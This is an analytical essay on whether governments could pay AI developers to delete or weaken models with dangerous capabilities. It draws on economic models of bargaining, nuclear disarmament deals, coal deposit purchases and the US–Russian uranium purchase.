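# Paying to retire or convert dangerous AI capabilities

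## What a payment to give up an AI capability would buy

In a purchase scheme, someone, usually a government, pays the holder of a dangerous or harmful thing to give it up. Governments have bought guns, weapon-grade uranium and polluting power plants to take them out of use. A government could in principle make the same offer to whoever holds an AI model with a dangerous capability, such as finding security holes in other people's software and writing the code to break in through them. The payment could be cash or anything else the holder values.

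No one seems to have tried this with AI. A news search on 4 December 2026 for payments or buybacks to delete AI models found no purchase scheme, though one search can't rule out a private deal. Other ideas put the burden on the holder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) discusses the rule that a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create an emergency shutdown authority (described by the commentator thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*), which is a power to give orders rather than an offer to buy.

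### What the holder has

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights. In each round, the model predicts a piece of text, and the training process measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it slightly. After enough rounds, the weights contain what the model has learned. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. The weights and some code to run them make up the working model.

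The largest open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, take up about one to two terabytes, so a portable hard drive can hold one. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* calls it the first open model of that size. The size of the file is the number of weights times the space each one takes, so 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes if rounded off to half a byte each. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report from IT之家 on K3's successor, gives the same two figures. The K3 files that Moonshot published take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A year earlier, the company's largest model took up 959 gigabytes, by Willison's count in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025).

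The finished weights are only part of the stock, meaning the capabilities that exist now and everything that carries them. During training, a developer saves snapshots, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't wipe out months of work. Training also spreads many instances of the weights across many chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that ordinary training therefore leaves copies in many places. The working state is also much larger than the finished weights. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer from 华尔街见闻 on K3's training, puts the whole system at tens of terabytes, including the bookkeeping that lets training continue. A holder who deletes the final weights but keeps a full checkpoint from the last week of training loses about a week's work.

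A contract that named only Moonshot's K3 would not cover models derived from it, such as K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built by training K3 further, as IT之家 reports. The French developer Mistral trained its Large 4 model for three extra weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, before it published the weights in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Outsiders also make derived models, and compressed versions of K3 appeared almost immediately after its release, according to Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*.

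A model can also descend more loosely from another through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the other model's outputs without using that model's weights. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, and Moonshot had not publicly responded, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. If the accusation is right, some of Fable's capabilities ended up in a model file that Anthropic has never held.

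The rest of the stock is the training code, the data and the people who know how to use them, all of which the developer would need to make the model again. Whoever holds the weights may not have these. Digital Trends reports that Moonshot published K3's weights but withheld its complete training data and parts of the process. That is normal. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Barnett thinks that only a fairly small number of researchers can push the frontier forward. A buyer can pay them to work on something else, but they would keep their knowledge.

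### Why the weights are the natural target

Finally, training a model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it afterwards takes a single cluster of only a few.

K3 is a concrete example. The easiest way to run it is on eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight comparable AMD ones, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of software for running models. Eight chips is the minimum, and the hardware notes in vLLM's *Kimi K3* call for several machines to handle real production traffic. Raymond estimates that practical speeds would take 12 to 16 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, with equipment costing 100 to 200 million yen (very roughly a million dollars). Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many chips it used to train K3, but 华尔街见闻 guesses a few thousand, well under Barnett's range. If that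 guess is right, training still took several hundred times as many chips as the minimum for running the model.

This gap is the main reason for a buyer to target the weights. They are the output of the one really expensive step, and they are specific to the model the buyer is worried about. Chips are not specific to a model, since the same eight chips can run a harmless one, and a holder who sells them can buy or rent eight more. Code and data do no damage until somebody pays for another training run, which anyone who has the weights can skip.

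The weights are also the easiest part to copy. A buyer who watches a company wipe one disk can't tell whether copies remain on others, and Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

### Retiring, downgrading and converting

Suppose a company has spent $200 million training a model called Heron. Heron writes ordinary software well, but it can also break into computer systems, and a government would like to pay the company to give up that capability.

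The government could pay the company to retire Heron, which means destroying every copy of its final weights, its checkpoints, and the models the company has derived from it. This would end Heron's ordinary programming help as well as the break-ins, so the company will want compensation for the model's whole value.

A downgrade requires less of the company. The company either replaces Heron with a generally weaker model, such as last year's, or limits what people can use Heron for. If it replaces Heron but keeps the weights, it can bring Heron back later. If it blocks requests about breaking into systems, the skill is still in the weights, and the block lasts only as long as the company maintains it.

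The most attractive deal on paper is to convert Heron: the company removes the ability to break in and keeps the useful rest. The holder gives up little, so the price should be low. What the buyer gets for it depends on how hard the change is to undo, and the measure of that is the restoration cost:

restoration cost = cost of regaining the capability after conversion ÷ cost of first producing it

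Heron learned to break into systems during its general training, so the full $200 million counts as the cost of first producing the skill. If $2 million of further training would bring the skill back after conversion, the restoration cost is 1% of the original cost, and the government has bought a short delay. At 80%, it would have bought something close to retirement without losing the programming help. The restoration cost also falls to nearly zero if the company keeps the unconverted Heron, since it could then restore the skill by copying a file. Every conversion therefore has to include retiring the original.

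Moonshot did something similar without being paid. It left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use. The effect was modest: Moonshot says the published model solves 81% of the problems on a cyber test, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Converting Heron would be different because it would mean removing a finished skill, not leaving data out of training. And if Moonshot tested an unrestricted version to get the 90.5%, it had a stronger model, which it did not destroy by publishing the weaker one.

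Taking Heron off the market is none of the three. Customers lose access, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Staff can still run the model, a thief can still steal it, and the company can resume sales at any time.

### Who would be selling

The simplest seller is a company with a closed model, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights. The company has a legal identity and a bank account, it knows roughly where its copies of the model are, and a court can hold it to a contract.

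A state programme is harder to deal with. Its model may serve military or intelligence purposes, and Barnett warns that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified AI research. The buyer would then be paying for a capability that it can't inspect and that the seller may not admit to having.

Publishers of open weights, such as Moonshot and Mistral, have nothing exclusive left to sell once the weights are out. Anyone may have downloaded a copy, nobody can recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards at little cost, as CFG explains. A publisher could still be paid to withhold the next model's weights, but there is little time to arrange this. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and had released those weights by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases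 Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A buyer who waited for the launch would have had less than two weeks each time to agree a price. The publisher may also not be after money. The motives CFG lists include a belief in open science and the hope that free models will drive demand for the developer's other products.

The remaining case is a thief with a stolen copy. Paying the thief is paying a ransom, and the thief can keep a duplicate after being paid. Barnett thinks that authorities might stop the spread when only a limited group has the weights, but that checking for further copies would be extremely difficult. Even if the thief kept the deal, the payment would remove only one of several copies, because the original owner still has the model.

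### Six conditions

A scheme has to meet six conditions to be worth its money.

A deal requires acceptance, which means the holder prefers the payment to keeping the capability. Someone who drives an old car to work every day will probably refuse €500 for it. For a closed-model company, the capability may be the main product. A state that believes its security depends on the model may not give it up at any price.

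Additionality is the part of the result that would not have happened without the payment. If a council pays a man to get rid of a fridge he had already arranged to have taken away, it has bought nothing. Moonshot again shows the risk, since a government that had paid it to leave out the cybersecurity data would have paid for something the company was willing to do for free. Higher acceptance can also mean lower additionality, because the holders who most readily accept a low offer are often those who were about to give up the capability anyway.

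Completeness means that the deal covers every copy and everything from which someone could cheaply rebuild one. A buyer who receives one copy still doesn't know how many others exist. In Heron's case, the deal would have to cover the checkpoints, compressed versions, derived models and anything on forgotten backups.

The payment must also buy permanence, meaning that the holder cannot cheaply regain what it gave up. A teenager who takes €20 to delete a game and reinstalls it that night has met every other term of the deal. For a converted model, the restoration cost measures permanence. Even a perfectly retired model gets cheaper to remake as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If cost follows computing power, remaking a $200 million Heron two years later would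 cost about $22 million at the slow end of that range and about $56,000 at the fast end. The range is far too wide to plan a budget around, but at either rate the model would eventually become cheap to remake.

A deal can satisfy all of this and still fail, because it covers only existing capabilities (the stock). Developers keep producing new ones (the flow), which may include what the buyer has just paid to remove. Residents who pool their money to buy out a noisy bar are no better off if another opens across the street. This kind of replacement can happen fast in AI. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. Moonshot's cyber test provides a small example. K3.1 Pro scored 81% after the company held back the data, while a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, scored 85.7% in the results that IT之家 published. The test is Moonshot's own, so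 the exact gap means little, but anyone who wanted the missing skill could have tried DeepSeek's model instead.

Finally, the scheme must not cause induced production, in which people build or keep capabilities because they expect to be paid to give them up. An AI developer could do this inconspicuously by leaving dangerous data in its training set, or by keeping an old model it would otherwise have deleted, and waiting for an offer.

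## What economic models predict

Acceptance is the first of these conditions. The standard argument that holders will accept goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who harm each other have a reason to bargain. Suppose Heron's skill at breaking into computers would earn its company $100 million and cost everyone else $500 million. If the public paid the company any amount between those two figures not to use the skill, both sides would be better off than if the company used it. If the law instead gave the public a right to be safe from Heron, the company would have to offer $500 million for permission, which is more than the skill would earn, so it wouldn't make the offer. The skill goes unused in either case, and the law only determines whether the public has to pay the company.

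Economists call this the Coase theorem. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad 2012) describes the theorem as assuming clear property rights and bargaining that costs nothing. Critics cited in the paper add that everyone affected has to take part in the bargaining, and that people often have reason not to. If Heron would cost each of a thousand firms $500,000, each firm would like the other 999 to pay. A government can avoid this problem by taxing all of them, though governments are also tempted to let each other pay.

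The assumption about property rights fails for goods that can be copied. A farmer who sells a field no longer has it, but a company that hands over Heron's weights can keep a copy. The buyer therefore needs the company to destroy its remaining copies, and checking that it has done so makes the bargain expensive, which makes the other assumption, that bargaining costs little, less realistic too.

A deal is harder to reach when more parties hold the capability. Suppose the harm stays at $500 million as long as anyone uses Heron, and each holder could earn $100 million from it. With six holders, the payments come to at least $600 million, which is more than the harm, so no deal is worth making. Even with two, the buyer gets no benefit until both have signed, so the second to sign can ask for nearly the whole benefit.

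### Being paid not to sell

The bargain above takes the harm as given, but an owner can also create it by choosing whom to sell to. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how such an owner could collect the most money. Their opening case is Ukraine, which inherited Soviet missiles in 1991. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared other countries might get them, and both paid Ukraine as it gave them up.

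In the model, an owner has one object. Each potential buyer gains something from having it and loses something if a rival gets it, and the loss can depend on which rival. If the owner keeps it, nobody gains or loses. The sale then has three steps:

1. The owner announces the rules and has to keep to them.
2. Each buyer decides whether to take part. The owner can't take money from a buyer who stays out, or force the object on one.
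3. Those who take part follow the rules, and the owner hands over the object or keeps it.

In an ordinary auction, someone who stays at home loses nothing. Here a buyer who stays at home still suffers if a rival wins. The owner can exploit this in step 1 by announcing that, if one buyer stays out, the object will go to whichever rival would hurt that buyer most. Each buyer will then pay up to its worst possible loss to prevent that. If everyone takes part, the most the owner can collect is:

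revenue = sum of all the buyers' worst losses + net gain from the best sale (or zero, if every sale has a net loss)

The net gain from a sale is what the object is worth to the winner minus what everyone else loses.

Suppose two rivals each value the object at 2 and lose 5 if the other gets it. If the owner sells to nobody, each rival pays 5 to keep the object from the other, and the owner collects 10. If the owner sells to one of them, the winner pays 7, which is 2 for the object and 5 to keep it from the other. The loser pays nothing, since its rival gets the object anyway. The formula gives the same result, since a sale has a net gain of 2 − 5 = −3 and so brings in 10 − 3 = 7. The owner therefore earns more by selling to nobody. Adding a third identical rival raises the no-sale revenue to 15, while a sale still brings in 7.

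Nobody ends up with the weapon, which is the best outcome for the group. But each rival has paid 5 for an outcome it would have had for free if the owner had never thought of selling.

The rivals could agree to boycott the sale. Under the owner's rules, the owner would then keep the object and collect nothing. But either rival could break the pact and buy the object for slightly less than 2. Jehiel and colleagues show that such pacts fail if the buyers can't pay each other. If they can, a group of buyers can usually find an agreement that leaves its members better off, although an owner who anticipates the agreement can design rules that tempt a member to break it. Governments that fear the same seller therefore have a good reason to negotiate together.

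The first rival will pay only if it believes the owner would otherwise sell to the second. In the example, this threat is partly credible, because if the first rival refuses to pay, the owner would rather sell to the second for 2 than get nothing. But the first rival could then offer 3 to stop the sale, and the owner would be tempted to accept. Knowing this, the first rival might well refuse to pay 5 at the start. Jehiel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the owner can commit to the rules it sets for the sale.

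The owner must also commit not to sell after collecting the 10. Ukraine could do that by destroying the missiles. An AI company would have to delete every copy of the model, since one leftover copy is still worth at least 2 to either rival.

Paying to retire a dangerous capability looks a lot like extortion, because the payer gets only the absence of a harm that the seller would otherwise cause. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2018), a think tank, describes states that bargain in this way with their ability to build a nuclear bomb. The other side may give in to their demands if the threat comes with an assurance that they will give up nuclear weapons. Both the threat and the assurance must be credible, because there is no reason to pay if the threat is empty or will be carried out anyway. I would distinguish compensation from extortion by what the owner would have done with no prospect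 of a payoff. A company loses real business if it gives up sales it was about to make, but not if it sought out alarming customers to frighten a government.

Jehiel and colleagues also studied the case where each buyer privately knows its own value for the object and the harm it would do to the others. In their example, two buyers draw both numbers at random between 0 and 1. The owner's best minimum price is 3/4, up from 1/2 if neither buyer could harm the other. Even a buyer whose value is too low to win pays 3/8, and the owner collects about 1.11 on average. But the outcome is no longer always best for the group, because a bid reflects what the object is worth to the bidder and not the damage the bidder would do with it. When the two are unrelated, the owner relies on the average damage and may sell to an unusually dangerous buyer.

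### Which capabilities to buy

*Buy Coal!* models replacement in a world where one group of countries wants less coal burned and the rest don't care. The other countries burn more coal if the group burns less, because the price falls, and they mine more if the group mines less, because the price rises. In most estimates that Harstad cites, this response offsets 5 to 25 percent of the group's reduction.

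His solution is for the group to buy coal deposits abroad and leave them in the ground, but only where the profit from mining is less than the harm the coal would do. Suppose each tonne of coal does $20 of harm, and the price will rise from $50 to $60 a tonne once the group has cut back. If a mine's costs are $55 a tonne, its owner earns $5 a tonne and will give up the coal for slightly more than that. If the costs are only $10, the owner earns $50 a tonne, and the group would have to pay at least that much to prevent $20 of harm. The group should therefore buy the mines with costs between $40 and $60 a tonne.

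Some of these mines, those with costs between $50 and $60, were not worth digging at the old price but would have opened as replacements. Once the group owns them, a slightly higher price does not increase foreign coal production, so the group can cut its own production without other countries replacing it. In Harstad's basic model, trading deposits produces the best overall outcome even though some countries never join the group.

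When some coal is dirtier than the rest, the group compares each deposit's harm with its owner's profit. The $10 mine would then be worth buying if its coal did more than $50 of harm per tonne.

For AI, this suggests that a buyer should look for capabilities that do a lot of harm but earn their holders little, and should also pay whoever would otherwise replace those holders. In Moonshot's case, DeepSeek's model would have been the replacement, so a government would have had to pay both companies.

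This approach suits AI models much less well than coal. A tonne of coal burns once, so a mine that stays open can replace only part of what the group has closed. A company with enough chips can serve every customer from one set of weights, so one seller the buyer missed may replace everything the buyer paid for. Harstad also stresses that deposits are tangible, well defined and possible to protect, whereas a file on a hidden disk is none of these.

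Even for coal, the result weakens if owners can look for new deposits. Harstad points out that an owner might search for a deposit just to sell it to the group, even if nobody would have mined it. The group could pay owners not to search, but only if it can write and enforce such contracts. In AI, the equivalent of searching is training another model, and a developer with enough chips and data can be much more confident of success than a geologist.

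Harstad also models how many countries join the paying group. In a simplified version with identical countries, only three join when there is no trade in deposits. With trade, the number depends on the price. If the group has to compensate a whole country for its losses, only two join, because being paid is more attractive than paying. If it has to compensate only the coal producers, every country may join, provided that coal users respond little to price compared with producers. A scheme that pays AI developers very generously could have the same trouble finding governments to fund it.

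### Why buyers wait, and when leasing is better

Even if one government is willing to pay and one company holds the only copy of Heron, the deal can fail. *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad, 2016) explains why, using as its main example a rainforest whose owner might cut it down. A buyer who only wants the trees left standing already has what it wants as long as the owner doesn't cut them, so it sees no reason to pay today. But if the buyer never pays, the owner will eventually cut them down.

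Harstad's 2013 working version models this as a game. Each year, the buyer first decides whether to buy. If it doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut. If the game lasts one year, the buyer knows the owner will cut, so it buys. If there is no final year, neither side can settle on one choice. If the buyer were sure to buy next year, the owner would wait for the money, and then the buyer wouldn't need to buy. If the owner were sure to cut, the buyer would buy right away, and then the owner would do better to wait.

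The way out is for both sides to be unpredictable. Let cutting down the forest stand for releasing Heron. As before, release earns the company $100 million and does $500 million of harm. The price of a sale is $200 million, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Call the yearly chance of a purchase *b* and the chance that the company releases an unsold Heron *c*. Each side has to be indifferent between acting now and waiting a year:

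company: 100 = 0.9 × [200*b* + 100(1 − *b*)], so *b* = 1/9

buyer: 200 = 500*c* + 0.9 × 200(1 − *c*), so *c* = 1/16

Each year, the government has a 1 in 9 chance of buying Heron. If it doesn't buy, the company has a 1 in 16 chance of releasing it. Eventually, the government buys Heron in two thirds of cases and the company releases it in the remaining third. This happens even though both sides know everything in the game and a deal in the first year would prevent $500 million of harm at a cost of $100 million in lost earnings.

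In the game, the company also gains by making the harmful use more profitable, but gains nothing by increasing the value of keeping Heron locked up. If it finds better-paying customers for break-ins, so that release earns $150 million, the yearly chance of a purchase triples to 1 in 3. The 2011 version of the paper adds that cutting is more likely when several buyers are interested, and that a more valuable forest is less likely to survive. A higher conservation value raises the price, which makes the buyer more reluctant.

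The risk of theft is one reason to expect less waiting with AI. Harstad's buyer loses nothing while the owner behaves, but a thief could take Heron's weights even if the company behaves well. If theft does the same $500 million of harm as release, it can replace *c* in the buyer's equation. The government should then buy immediately if the yearly risk of theft is above 1 in 16, or about 6 percent, whatever it thinks of the company's intentions.

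The government could also use a lease, paying the company each year to keep Heron locked up. A rent of $20 million a year forever is worth the same as $200 million now. The waiting problem comes back, because the government would rather not pay in any year when the company would keep Heron locked up anyway. With these numbers, the government pays the rent in 5 years out of 9 on average, and the company again has a 1 in 16 chance of releasing Heron in any year it isn't paid. That gives a 25 percent chance of release within ten years, compared with 28 percent if the two sides can only agree on a sale. Over a longer period a sale is much safer, because the risk of release ends once the sale is made, while under a lease it continues until Heron is eventually released.

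Leasing still has an advantage, because a rainforest's local owner can often keep illegal loggers out more cheaply than a distant buyer can. Harstad therefore concludes in the 2016 paper that leasing is better than buying if and only if the value of the harmful use and the buyer's cost of protection are both large. In *Buy Coal!* he also suggests leasing where a country might sell a deposit and later seize it back.

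If a company deletes every copy of a model, nothing is left to guard, which favours a purchase. But if the company might have kept a copy, the government has to keep monitoring it after paying the full price. With a lease, the government can at least stop paying if it finds the model in use. I think this makes leasing better suited to AI than to forests, although the argument goes beyond Harstad's economic model, in which a seller can't keep a hidden copy.

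### Offers to a programme that isn't finished

In the previous examples the capability already exists, but a government might prefer to stop a project before it is finished. Bas and Coe studied such deals for states that are trying to build nuclear weapons, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). In their theory, a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would happen without it, and is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success.

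The late deal has to be more generous, but it is also backed by a stronger threat, because the other side can respond to cheating with immediate conflict. An early deal can be enforced only with sanctions. For an AI company, a shutdown order could partly serve as the stronger threat, so the emergency authority in the FRONTIER Act might make a purchase scheme more effective instead of replacing it.

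The prospect of a large offer later can lead a developer to refuse a smaller one now. Suppose a government offers a developer $100 million to stop now. If the developer carries on, it will spend another $50 million and have a 50 percent chance of getting far enough to receive an offer of $400 million. Carrying on is worth 0.5 × 400 − 50 = $150 million on average, so the developer turns down the early offer. Bas and Coe find that states also refuse an early deal when they expect a later one.

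The government would like to announce that it will never make the late offer. But the developer knows that if the project succeeds, paying $400 million may be better for the government than the alternatives.

### When a scheme creates what it pays to remove

The developer in that example had already started. A scheme can also persuade someone to start. Suppose a model costs *K* to build and earns *R* from other uses whether or not a government buys it out. The developer expects a payment *V* with probability *q*. Its expected profit is *qV* + *R* − *K*, so it builds the model if:

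*qV* > *K* − *R*

Building a model is profitable on average if the chance of payment times the payment exceeds the model's cost minus its other returns. Suppose a model costs $800 million and would earn $300 million from ordinary customers. Without a payment scheme, it would lose $500 million, and no sensible company would build it. If the company sees a 30 percent chance that a government will pay $2 billion to have the model destroyed, the expected payment is 0.3 × $2 billion = $600 million, so building it earns $100 million on average. Any chance above 25 percent would be enough to make it profitable on average.

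The scheme leads companies to build models that would otherwise lose up to $600 million. It doesn't affect projects that would make money anyway or lose more than that. A higher payment widens the range. At $3 billion and the same 30 percent chance, a company would build models that would otherwise lose up to $900 million. But a higher payment is also how a buyer gets more existing holders to accept. The range narrows if selling a model means giving up some of its ordinary income, since only the payment minus the lost income counts.

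The economist Wallace Mullin applied similar reasoning to gun buybacks in 2001 and showed that repeated programmes can raise gun purchases. If someone pays $300 for a gun and sees a 50 percent chance of selling it to the city for $100, the gun's expected net price is $250. Some people will buy a gun at that price who wouldn't have bought one for $300. A single buyback that nobody expected doesn't have this effect. Field studies have tried to measure whether people respond this way.

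A cut-off date makes the programme more like a surprise. The government announces that it will pay only for models that existed before a set date. That date should be no later than the day of the announcement, or developers will rush to finish models in time to qualify. If developers believe the announcement, *q* falls to zero for any new model, and the company in the example again faces a certain loss of $500 million.

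Developers may not believe that the government will stick to the cut-off. Once somebody has built a new model that could do $5 billion of harm, paying $2 billion for it looks sensible whatever the rules say. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the government will make an exception. Its chance of payment then falls from 30 to 15 percent, the expected payment is $300 million, and it still won't build. The cut-off works in this example unless the company puts the chance of an exception above 83 percent. But if the payment were $5 billion, a 34 percent chance would be enough for the company to build. So a cut-off needs to be much more believable when developers know that the buyer is rich or frightened.

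A cut-off also doesn't stop companies from keeping old models in the hope of a payment. The same condition applies, except that *K* is now the cost of keeping the model, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. If secure storage costs $1 million, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $2 billion payment covers it. So the buyer also needs a closing date, after which it won't pay even for old models.

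### If the buyer can't see what it got

These models assume that the buyer can observe delivery. The rivals in the 1996 auction know who has the weapon. A country can tell whether a mine it paid to close is open, and Harstad's buyer can see whether the trees are standing. A related model by Bas and Coe comes closest to dropping this assumption, since one state sees only part of another's progress towards a bomb. This can lead to surprise weapons and to wars that may be mistaken. But the uncertainty is about how far a programme has got, and a state can at least count the warheads or missiles that another hands over.

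A buyer can't count copies of Heron that way. Suppose honest companies delete the model and cheats keep a copy, which later does the full $500 million of harm. An honest company won't sell for less than the $100 million it could earn by using Heron, but a cheat gives up nothing by selling, so an offer of $50 million attracts only cheats. At $200 million both kinds accept, and the government breaks even if 40 percent of the sellers are honest, since 0.4 × $500 million = $200 million. The government can't learn that percentage from any of the models, but it would matter much less if an honest company could prove that it had deleted everything.

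## Purchases of nuclear material and missiles between states

The United States accepted a similar uncertainty in 1993, when it agreed to buy 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium from Russia without any right to watch Russian technicians take warheads apart. Russia diluted the uranium until it was fit only for power stations, and American utilities used it as fuel. The deal was a conversion because Russia removed the property that made the uranium dangerous and still sold the material.

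Thomas Neff, a researcher at MIT, had proposed the idea in a 1991 newspaper article. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, two former officials in Moscow, recall in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* that their government wanted hard currency for a nuclear industry that had lost much of its state funding. Many Western experts doubted that the collapsing Soviet state could keep its arsenal secure.

The plan was to dilute 10 tonnes of warhead uranium a year for five years and 30 tonnes a year after that, according to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), a State Department adviser's account that is mostly about what went wrong. The last delivery reached Baltimore in December 2013, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013). World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* reports that uranium for about 20,000 warheads was turned into 15,259 tonnes of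 reactor fuel.

The deal also helped to pay for Ukraine's disarmament, the opening example in Jehiel and colleagues' paper. Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium in some 1,900 strategic warheads it was sending to Russia. The United States advanced Russia $160 million so that Russia could compensate Ukraine with reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance in diluted uranium.

### The price

A power company pays separately for natural uranium and for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. Enrichment plants charge by the separative work unit, a measure of effort, and the two sides settled on $82.10 a unit. The 500 tonnes contained about 92 million units, worth about $7.5 billion, and the natural uranium brought the expected total to about $12 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*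 (2000), an audit for the US Congress.

Russia had trouble getting paid for the natural uranium in the fuel. American producers had complained in 1991 that the Soviet Union was selling uranium too cheaply, and in 1992 the Commerce Department demanded a deposit of 116 percent of the value of these imports. It later exempted the enrichment work in the warhead uranium, but not the natural uranium. USEC, the American company that bought the fuel, therefore paid Russia for two thirds of each delivery, and the remaining third accumulated as natural uranium that Russia could hardly sell in the United States. Russia halted deliveries three times over this, and other disputes caused two more delays. By the end of 1999, deliveries were 19 tonnes behind schedule.

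In March 1999 the US government spent $325 million on the uranium left over from two years of deliveries and promised to keep it off the market for ten years. Three Western companies took options on most of the rest.

The government sold USEC to private investors in 1998, while the deal was under way. Market prices then fell while the price USEC owed Russia stayed fixed, and USEC asked the government for $200 million to continue. It dropped the request after officials started interviewing replacements.

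In Russia, critics called the price daylight robbery, and at a parliamentary hearing in 1999 they proposed pulling out of the deal. Rybachenkov, testifying for the Foreign Ministry, answered that the nuclear industry depended on the money and that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Parliament rejected the proposal. The deal supplied almost 3 percent of the Russian government's revenue that year. By the end, it had brought in about $17 billion, the US energy secretary told The Moscow Times (*Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal*). That works out to $850,000 per warhead.

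American taxpayers paid only a small part of the price of the Russian uranium, because utilities bought it for fuel. It generated about 10 percent of US electricity. American uranium companies and their workers bore much of the cost, and USEC closed one of its two enrichment plants. A government that pays to have an AI model deleted can't recover the price, because it has nothing to sell.

### What the inspectors could see

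The obvious way for Russia to cheat was to enrich natural uranium to 4.4 percent, ship it as diluted warhead material and keep the actual warhead material. Russia had a motive to do so because the United States freely admitted enrichment from warheads but restricted ordinary Russian fuel.

Deliveries began in June 1995, but American inspectors did not visit a plant until February 1996. About a third of the fuel that Russia shipped through 1998 came from plants that the monitoring rules did not yet cover, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999). US officials chose this because they wanted the uranium out of Russia while they negotiated the details.

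In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger checks in return for a $100 million advance on later deliveries. This gave the United States better access without raising the price.

Inspectors could seal containers, copy the accounting records and watch Russian technicians measure the uranium with American instruments. They could visit most plants six times a year, for up to five days each time, with 30 working days' notice. At one plant in the Urals they had a permanent office and daily access, but Russian technicians took and analysed only 11 samples there in more than two and a half years. Those samples confirmed that the plant was diluting weapon-grade uranium.

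Monitoring later improved. Inspectors took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year with portable detectors, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which supplied the detectors. American instruments on the outside of the pipes also continuously recorded the uranium's enrichment and flow, although their specification allowed a 20 percent error in flow.

Russia kept the inspectors out of the plants that dismantled warheads. They also couldn't watch workers cut the bomb parts into chips, because the shapes of the parts were secret. They could see sealed containers in storage and, later, metal chips. The instruments on the pipes couldn't detect whether the uranium had ever been in a warhead.

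The checks found one irregular cylinder, which the United States refused in 1997. USEC bought it two years later under a separate commercial agreement.

Nobody verified how much uranium Russia kept. The US Energy Information Administration estimated the stock at 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994, but Russia treats the actual figure as secret. The purchase could still work without a baseline declaration (a seller's statement of everything it has) because each tonne burned in an American reactor is gone, however much remains in Russia.

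### How hard dilution is to undo

Uranium-235 and the far more common uranium-238 are the same chemical element, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which exploit the small difference in weight. Engineers calculate the effort by giving each kilogram a value that depends only on *x*, the fraction that is uranium-235:

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

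The work a plant has to do is the increase in total value:

work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

Feed is what goes into the plant, and tails are the leftovers. Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of uranium at 90 percent and leaves tails at 0.3 percent. The uranium-235 in the feed must equal the uranium-235 in the product and tails, which determines the amounts:

| Feed | Feed needed | Tails | Calculation | Work |
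| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 218.2 kg | 217.2 kg | 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 | 193 units |
| Reactor fuel, 4.4% | 21.9 kg | 20.9 kg | 1.758 + 20.9 × 5.771 − 21.9 × 2.808 | 61 units |

Restoring the material would therefore take 61 ÷ 193, or about 32 percent, of the original enrichment work. Most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, when the plant has to process ten times as much material. The same formula gives 5.5 million units for the 915 tonnes of fuel that Russia made in a full year, which matches Timbie's figure.

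Restoring one kilogram of the diluted warhead uranium would take 61 units of enrichment work, which cost about $5,000 at the contract price. A warhead's worth of uranium in the deal was 25 kilograms, so restoring that much would cost about $125,000, which would not have deterred Russia. Russia also had the centrifuges, and used about 4 million units of work a year just to make the slightly enriched uranium that it mixed with the warhead material. Restoring the 30 tonnes it diluted in a year would take about 1.8 million units. In theory, the same centrifuges could have done that in less than six months, though engineers would have had to rearrange them first.

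A thief without an enrichment plant couldn't have re-enriched the diluted uranium at any price. Dilution therefore protected the uranium from thieves right away, but protection against Russia itself came from shipping the fuel abroad and burning it. The cost of restoring an AI model's dangerous capabilities could vary in the same way between a well-equipped developer and an amateur.
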